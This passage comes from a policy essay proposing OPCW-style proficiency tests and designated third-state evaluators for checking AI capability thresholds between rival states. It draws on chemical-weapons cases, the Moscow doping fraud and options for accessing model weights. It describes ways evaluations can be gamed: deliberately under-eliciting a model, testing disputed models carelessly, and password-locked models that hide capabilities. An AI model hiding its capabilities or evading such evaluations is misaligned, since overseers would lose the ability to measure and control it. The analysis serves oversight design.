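| Quarterly | 3 | 1 | $4g$ | $2.5g$ |

The yearly schedule is close to that of the OPCW's biomedical test, and the half-yearly schedule resembles that of its environmental programme. For the eleventh biomedical test, the OPCW planned to send the samples on 27 February 2026 and discuss the preliminary results on 15 July.

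Suppose evaluators raised their typical budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt over a year. The illustrative model's score would rise from 17.5 to 30 percent, or about one point a month. With $g = 1$ and a threshold of 20 percent, an evaluator on the yearly schedule could clear a model that would score 36 percent with the best methods, because the evaluator would measure only 19 percent. On the quarterly schedule, an evaluator could clear only models that would score below 24 percent with the best methods. Real gains would probably come less evenly, since AISI found that large budgets rarely made a difference before November 2025.

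But testing more often may not catch a lagging evaluator much sooner. Suppose the organiser fails an evaluator only when it is at least 10 points behind, and $g$ is again 1. An evaluator that has stopped learning is 12 points behind at its first yearly test and gets its failing result five months later, at month 17. In quarterly tests it is 3, 6 and 9 points behind and passes each time. It fails the fourth test, at month 12, and gets the result at month 13. Quarterly testing catches it only four months sooner, entirely because the results come back faster.

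The organiser could set a stricter pass mark, but a smaller gap is much harder to distinguish from chance. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 4,200 separate tasks on each side, compared with 385 for a 10-point gap. The quarterly schedule therefore gives its full benefit only if evaluators learn better methods after every round, even when they pass. A results meeting could teach these methods if the most successful evaluators explained what they had done.

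Computing for four rounds a year would cost each participant little, at about $3,850 a round or $15,400 a year. Staff time would cost more. An evaluator that spent 40 staff days on each round would use 160 a year, most of one person's working time. At 385 tasks a round, the organiser would need 1,540 new tasks a year, and it would have to establish a reference value for each new model.

Releasing results within a month would also be difficult. The OPCW's 2026 schedule allows 88 days between sending the samples and discussing the preliminary results for the spring environmental test, and 116 for the autumn one. The two-week comment period alone would take up half the month. An AI organiser could save time by grading automatically, though people would still have to look at suspected cheating. Preparation needn't cause delays, because different teams could work on successive rounds. The OPCW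 already has volunteers for some rounds two years ahead.

Holding one graded test a year and ungraded exercises in the other three quarters might be cheaper. Ungraded exercises need less checking and give governments less to dispute, and they would still let evaluators compare methods, as the biotoxin exercises did for chemists. But an evaluator that ignored the exercises would keep its standing until the yearly test.

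The organiser could also call an extra round whenever the scores of its unchanged models jumped by, say, five points. If gains come in bursts, this would time the tests for when they are most useful, and evaluators wouldn't have to take one after a quarter without changes.

### Methods that attackers could use

All of this assumes that evaluators will share the methods that work. Chemists can share theirs with little risk, because a better way to detect a nerve agent in blood is not much help in making one. Chinese and American laboratories therefore contribute to the same free manual. An elicitation method that makes a model better at hacking for an evaluator would do the same for a criminal. It may also have commercial value, since a developer could build it into a product.

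Some methods are not sensitive. It is already public, for example, that models do better with larger budgets. Specialised tools for breaking into a particular kind of system would be sensitive, as would training examples that bring out skill with pathogens. Nobody knows how much of $g$ comes from each kind of method. If most of it comes from simple techniques, evaluators could share nearly everything that matters.

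An evaluator with a better method also has a selfish reason not to share it. It can already get top marks, and sharing the method would raise the standard for everyone, including itself. Its government may want to keep the method for its own hackers. The reference value would then stay too low, because it would be based on methods that somebody had already improved on. The scheme could reward sharing, much as the OPCW gives an A to laboratories that prepare samples. For instance, it could excuse an evaluator from the next round if its method raised the reference value.

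The organiser could also share only part of a method. It could run the evaluator's method on its own computers and publish the new score with a rough description, such as "longer attempts with better summaries". Before raising the reference value, it might ask two more designated evaluators to repeat the result, much as the Validation Group requires three specialists to approve new data. The remaining evaluators would know the score was possible but would have to work out how to reach it.

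Failing them at once would be unfair, so the organiser might allow two rounds before the new score counted. On the quarterly schedule this adds six months, and the longest lag grows from $4g$ to $10g$, nearly as long as with half-yearly tests and open sharing. The organiser would have to weigh that delay against the risk of a leak for each method.

A government that refuses to share a method is also judging how long it can keep the method secret. If a rival's hackers would find the same technique within a few months, the government gains little by withholding it. Until then, the rival's evaluator may clear models that the better method would have shown to exceed the threshold.

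## Using designated evaluators when rival states disagree

If one state's evaluators have better methods than another's, the two governments will eventually disagree about a real model, perhaps one a company wants to release that week. OPCW laboratories have worked under similar pressure in cases where states accused each other of lying. Those cases show fairly clearly which parts of a dispute competent laboratories can settle.

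### How an authentic sample is handled

A laboratory's finding is unreliable if somebody could have tampered with the sample on the way. The OPCW therefore keeps a chain of custody, a written record of who held the sample, when, and how they sealed it. According to the OPCW, proficiency tests also cover chain of custody, so a laboratory can't earn designation through good chemistry alone. The Verification Annex, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, protects the samples that inspectors carry across borders by making them inviolable and exempt from customs duties.

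The Director-General chooses at least two designated laboratories, and each receives a portion of the sample along with a blank and a spiked (or positive) control, as in a proficiency test. If a laboratory finds a chemical in the blank or misses one in the positive control, the OPCW has reason to doubt the rest of its report. The laboratories must return any unused material, and the Secretariat must account for it.

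The OPCW doesn't give member states the laboratories' full reports, because these could reveal which laboratories did the work, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). This makes it harder for an accused government to pressure a laboratory, but the government also has to take the OPCW's word for what the laboratories found.

### Sarin in Syria, 2013

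On 29 April 2013 a woman in the Syrian town of Saraqeb fell ill with symptoms of nerve agent poisoning and died within a day. The Syrian government and its opponents were accusing each other of chemical attacks at the time. A United Nations mission obtained tissue from her body several weeks later and passed it to the OPCW.

John, van der Schans and colleagues (2017), in *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013*, describe what happened next. OPCW chemists escorted the repackaged samples separately to a German military institute in Munich and to TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Neither laboratory knew that the other was involved, and each used its own procedures. (Official biomedical tests had not yet begun, so the OPCW had no biomedical grades to go by when it chose them.)

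Sarin breaks down too quickly to find intact in a body, so the chemists looked for one of its breakdown products and for fragments attached to blood proteins, which can last for weeks. They compared the woman's tissue with clean tissue from other bodies and with clean tissue they had spiked, and found both kinds of trace. John and colleagues consider the evidence unambiguous. They add that the same traces could come from two close relatives of sarin, though all three are nerve agents that the Convention controls.

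The UN mission was more cautious about the attack itself. In its final report in December 2013, it said the evidence suggested small-scale use of chemical weapons in Saraqeb. But it had no soil or munitions from the site under its own chain of custody, so it couldn't link the dead woman to the alleged event. The two laboratories had shown that a nerve agent poisoned her, but their tests of her tissue couldn't identify who had released it.

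### The control sample at Salisbury

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. According to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018), Britain asked the OPCW to identify the chemical, and OPCW staff collected the samples. Four designated laboratories analysed them and confirmed British scientists' finding that the chemical was a nerve agent of the Novichok group. Britain said that Russia had smeared it on a door handle, and Russia denied any involvement.

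Two days after the OPCW sent its report to Britain, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia had received confidential information from a Swiss laboratory at Spiez that had analysed the samples. PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* reports that he said the samples contained BZ, an incapacitating agent, and its precursor. He said that BZ had been in the arsenals of the United States, Britain and other NATO countries, and that the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it. RFE/RL reports that he cited a laboratory document dated 27 March.

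The OPCW answered in a closed meeting of its Council on 18 April and published its statement. The precursor, known as 3Q, was in a control sample that the OPCW Laboratory had prepared, and two laboratories had correctly reported finding it. The control sample was unrelated to the samples from Salisbury, in which the laboratories had identified no other chemical. TASS, the Russian state news agency, also reported this denial. Britain's ambassador called Lavrov's statement a breach of the Convention, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018).

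Lavrov's claim worked because it was partly true. A laboratory had reported a BZ precursor, and the person best placed to explain it wasn't free to discuss it. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) recounts that a Spiez spokesman told Russian journalists that his laboratory was "contractually bound" to confidentiality and that the OPCW had refused Russia's request to name the laboratories. The member states had to rely on the OPCW's account of its own control sample.

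The OPCW could have protected itself by recording in advance what the controls contained, in a form it couldn't alter later. For example, it could have written a description of each control before the samples left and published a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. In a dispute, it could then have released the file for anyone to check against the fingerprint. An AI scheme should probably do this for every control model, because a state that dislikes a result will search the evaluators' records for something to quote.

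Russia also objected that it had no part in the inquiry. It proposed a joint investigation with Britain, which the Council rejected on 4 April by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. No laboratory result could have resolved this objection.

### Douma, where the chemistry was weaker

The next dispute had already begun with an attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, which killed at least 40 people. OPCW inspectors soon arrived in Damascus but had to wait there because somebody had shot at a UN security team sent ahead of them, according to Verdict. They reached the site two weeks after the attack. Western governments blamed the Syrian air force, while Syria and Russia said that the government's opponents had staged the scene.

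The designated laboratories found no nerve agent, but they did find chlorinated compounds, which can come from either chlorine gas or household bleach. The OPCW's investigators therefore had to combine the laboratory results with witness accounts and with calculations about two gas cylinders found at the site. In March 2019 they concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

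An engineering assessment then leaked in which an OPCW employee argued that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air. Russia used it to attack the report. The Director-General stood by the report's conclusion. An inquiry he commissioned found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality, and he said their views rested on incomplete information. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team, with the newer power to name those responsible, concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. Syria and Russia rejected that finding too.

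### What shared competence settled

Russian, Chinese, Iranian, British and American laboratories all earned As in the fifty-eighth test, so none of these governments can plausibly claim that its rivals' chemists cannot identify a nerve agent. One of the two Russian laboratories belongs to the institute where Soviet chemists developed the Novichok agents. When the evidence was strong, the laboratories made it hard to dispute what the substance was. After an attack on the Syrian town of Khan Sheikhun in 2017, four designated laboratories found signs of sarin or a similar substance, and the Director-General called the results "incontrovertible", according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW Director-General Shares Incontrovertible Laboratory Results Concluding Exposure to Sarin* (2017). Russia later argued mostly about how the sarin had got there.

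A dispute over an AI threshold would be easier in one way, because everyone would know whose model it was. But the measurement would be less certain than at Salisbury. A score near a threshold would be more like the chlorine compounds at Douma, since another team might have chosen different prompts and tools. Competent people could disagree in good faith about the same records, which would make bad-faith objections harder to identify.

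### The Moscow anti-doping laboratory

A proficiency grade is also weak evidence of how a laboratory will act when its own government has an interest in the result. Russia's anti-doping laboratory in Moscow held WADA accreditation, so it had been passing the agency's tests. In 2016 Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor appointed by WADA to investigate, reported that the laboratory had been sending its positive findings to the Russian sports ministry. A deputy minister decided which athletes to protect, and the laboratory then recorded their samples as clean. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, where the Moscow laboratory's director ran the testing, staff passed bottles through a hole in the wall at night so that others could replace the urine.

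The fraud depended on the laboratory's competence, because it had to detect the drugs before anyone could decide which findings to hide. A harder proficiency test would have made it better at detecting them. Insiders, including the laboratory's former director, exposed the scheme, and WADA withdrew the accreditation. When WADA obtained the laboratory's data in 2019, it found that someone had deleted and altered records.

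The OPCW's procedure would make this kind of fraud difficult. A dishonest laboratory would have to report correctly on the control samples while lying about the authentic one, without knowing which other laboratory might contradict it. The Moscow laboratory mostly tested Russia's own athletes, and no second laboratory was in a position to contradict its results. A scheme in which each state's evaluator clears that state's own models would have the same weakness, however strict its tests were.

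### What each state wants the score to be

A state whose model crosses a threshold may have to warn a rival, delay a release or share information, so it has a reason to under-elicit its own models. This is easy to do and hard to prove, because an evaluator can stop at 10 million tokens, leave out a tool or assign someone inexperienced, and each choice will look like an ordinary way to save time or money.

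The same state would like its rival's models to score high. But dishonestly raising a score is harder than lowering one, because a model that really solves a task has shown that it can. To overstate a rival's model, an evaluator has to use more resources than the treaty assumes an attacker has, put part of the solution in the prompt, or count cheating as success. All of these leave evidence in the full record of the attempts.

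A rival state's evaluator is a useful tester because it has the strongest reason to look for hidden abilities, and others can check its findings. This suggests giving little weight to a low score that comes only from a state's own evaluator, but counting a high score from any evaluator if another can repeat it.

These incentives won't always hold. A state may want its own model to look strong, to impress customers or rivals. It may also understate the capabilities of a rival's model because the best way to elicit them is a hacking method that its intelligence service wants to keep secret. If a third state's evaluator always tested the model too, the scheme would depend less on guessing these motives correctly.

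### One disputed model

Suppose state X must warn state Y before releasing any model that solves at least 20 percent of an agreed set of hacking tasks, with 20 million tokens per attempt. X's evaluator reports 16 percent. Y reports 27 percent after testing a preview version that X gave to a few foreign companies. The secretariat should first collect both sets of records, because X's evaluator and Y may have tested different versions or counted cheating differently, and checking this would take almost no effort.

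If the records don't explain the gap, the secretariat has to choose evaluators from third states. X and Y will both want to veto some of them. The Convention has a workable rule for similar disputes over inspectors' nationality and background. A state may reject an inspector in advance and may object to an accepted one at any time, but once the OPCW has notified it of an inspection, the state can't have anyone removed from that team. If rejections leave the OPCW unable to staff its inspections, the Director-General takes the problem to the Council.

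An AI version would also need a cap on rejections, or a state could remove the strongest evaluators and leave the weak ones. With nine third-state evaluators and two rejections for each side, at least five would remain, and the secretariat could draw two by lot. Finding nine would be difficult. For chemistry, the OPCW could turn to laboratories with recent A grades in Singapore, India, Pakistan, Sweden and Slovakia. The network of government AI institutes had only ten founding members, most of them allies of the United States, so China might accept Singapore and Kenya but few others.

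The evaluators' identities would also be harder to hide, because an AI evaluator may have to connect to X's computers, whereas a chemist in a distant laboratory never meets the accused government. The secretariat could route all the work through its own account, but X's engineers might still recognise a team from the way it writes prompts.

### Access to weights that cannot travel

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has a copy of them has the whole model. A laboratory gains nothing by keeping a gram of contaminated soil, but if weights were sent out as split samples, every portion would be a complete copy of a product that may have cost billions of dollars to make. X won't send the weights to a laboratory abroad, and doing so would be reckless.

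X and Y would have to choose among several kinds of access, each of which leaves one of them with something to fear.

| Access | What X could fear | What Y could doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators receive the weights | A thief or spy copies the model | X may have sent a weaker version |
| Evaluators query the model on X's computers | A rival trains its own model on the answers | X may filter answers or swap models |
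| Evaluators work inside X's data centre | Visitors learn about other projects | X may watch the evaluators and copy their methods |
| Both use a small cluster that each has inspected | The other side has hidden a flaw in it | The same, and whether X loaded the right model |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, divide this problem into getting the right model, protecting both parties and testing well. To protect both parties, they suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and hide each side's data from the other. X would not see the evaluators' prompts, and the evaluators would not see the weights. The chip could also confirm that the weights under test match those X later releases. But Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not withstand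 attacks by a well-resourced state. They are more hopeful that access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could make up for missing technology.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add small clusters that both sides can physically secure. They say these still have to be built, and that hardware-based checks can probably be evaded until there is much more research. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need less preparation, and it was insiders who exposed the Moscow laboratory.

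*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Some on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Ansari argues that the hardware is secure enough if any break-in leaves traces, which is roughly the standard for the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

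Those timetables are for monitoring large numbers of chips, and testing one disputed model in one guarded building should take much less time. Two states could start with chips that a third state bought at random, a room that both had searched, and guards from each side. The evaluators would need permission to train the model further, since training on a few examples can undo a password lock and prompting alone may not. They would leave with scores and records, and both states would watch X's staff erase the weights.

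None of this would reveal a model that X has kept secret. Baker and colleagues separate checking a state's declared AI work from checking that it has no undeclared work. Even a perfect evaluation covers only declared work, so Y would still wonder whether X had a better model elsewhere. The treaty also needs a default rule for cases where X refuses access altogether. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume that the refusal hides a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

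### When the evaluators disagree

The two third-state evaluators would test X's model along with two controls supplied by the secretariat. The positive control would be a model that strong teams have already got to score 30 percent on similar tasks. The blank would be a small model that has never scored above about 3 percent. Suppose each evaluator runs each model on 200 tasks and reports these results.

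| | Positive control (30%) | Blank (3%) | X's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 19% | 2% | 14% |
| Evaluator B | 29% | 4% | 24% |

Without the controls, the secretariat would have one score on each side of the threshold and no good reason to prefer either. The positive control shows that A missed about 11 points that other teams could reach, so its score of 14 percent is weak evidence that X's model is safe. The blank shows that B wasn't putting the answers in its prompts, because that would have raised the small model's score too. The secretariat can make this argument without mentioning where A and B come from, which makes it easier for X to accept, or at least harder to reject in public.

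In chemistry, the controls can look the same as the authentic sample, but AI evaluators may quickly recognise X's model by its style. An evaluator that wanted to help X could then test the controls thoroughly and the disputed model carelessly. The secretariat could reduce the risk by requiring the same settings and staff time for all three, and by doing its own run of B's method on X's model.

B's result still isn't conclusive. On 200 tasks, a score of 24 percent has a standard error of 3 points, so it is only 1.3 standard errors above the threshold. If the model's real success rate with B's method is 24 percent, the number of new tasks needed for an 80 percent chance of showing that it exceeds 20 percent, at the 5 percent level, is

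$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} + 0.84\sqrt{0.24 \times 0.76}}{0.04}\right)^2 \approx 650$$

The computing would cost only about $2,600 at AISI's average price. Writing 650 hacking tasks that neither side has seen would be much harder and take longer than X's company wants to wait.

The treaty should therefore specify what happens while the result is uncertain. If a state only has to warn its rival, a doubtful result should be enough to require the warning, because an unnecessary one does little harm. If X had to stop the release, it would demand better proof, and Y would answer that a harmful model could already be released by the time the proof arrived. The two states would find it easier to agree on these rules before either had a model near the threshold.

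### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun talking about AI but are nowhere near an arrangement like this. In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ mainly in that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

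On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is a plausible first step towards proficiency tests, because comparing methods is part of what happens at an OPCW results meeting.

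The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November produced less. In its account, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi more generally as wanting AI to remain under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

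VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding on military AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

At the start of December, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year, the American and Chinese militaries were also talking regularly. In November they held working groups on crisis communications and on dangerous encounters at sea. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly, partly because American officials disagreed about it.

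### Whether rivals would accept the scheme

The best evidence that rival states might share a testing scheme is that Russia never left the OPCW's network. It attacked the Salisbury findings, lost the votes and rejected the conclusions on Douma, yet eight years later two of its laboratories were still taking the same proficiency test as Britain's and America's. A government can apparently accept the scheme while rejecting particular results. It also has a reason to take part, since it would find it harder to dispute other countries' chemical analyses without designated laboratories of its own.

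Baker and colleagues point out that shared dangers have pushed enemies to cooperate before, as when the Cuban Missile Crisis led the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate on nuclear weapons. A proficiency scheme would also require much less of states than a full treaty. Each state could have its evaluators tested on someone else's harmless model without giving foreigners access to its own. Each government would learn how good the other's evaluators were, and so how much weight to give their reports.

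A dispute over a real model requires much more, and the case against using designated evaluators is stronger here. The Convention bans weapons that almost every state says it doesn't want, so a state that admits inspectors is supposed to have nothing to lose. But X's model is legal, valuable and possibly useful to its army. The 650 tasks in the example, at up to 20 million tokens each, could produce several billion tokens of text, and American officials already worry about Chinese companies training their models on the outputs of American models.

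American policy is also moving away from any binding scheme. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A Chinese evaluator with fewer or slower chips might not finish its long attempts in a proficiency round within 15 days, and China would then say, with some justice, that the United States had arranged the failure. Running every evaluator's attempts on one shared cluster would remove this complaint, if Washington allowed Chinese staff to use the cluster.

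Better tests may not reassure either side. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans keep concluding that China is catching up or winning. People ask what the benchmarks miss, or whether China has some secret advantage. Qian thinks the anxiety is largely psychological and that Americans have never settled how large a lead would be enough.

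Qian is probably right that a better number won't calm people who distrust all numbers. But the benchmarks she describes come from outsiders testing public models. Y would have more trouble dismissing a low score if its own evaluator had tried for two weeks, with full access, to get a higher one. A government determined to worry could still worry that X was hiding another model.
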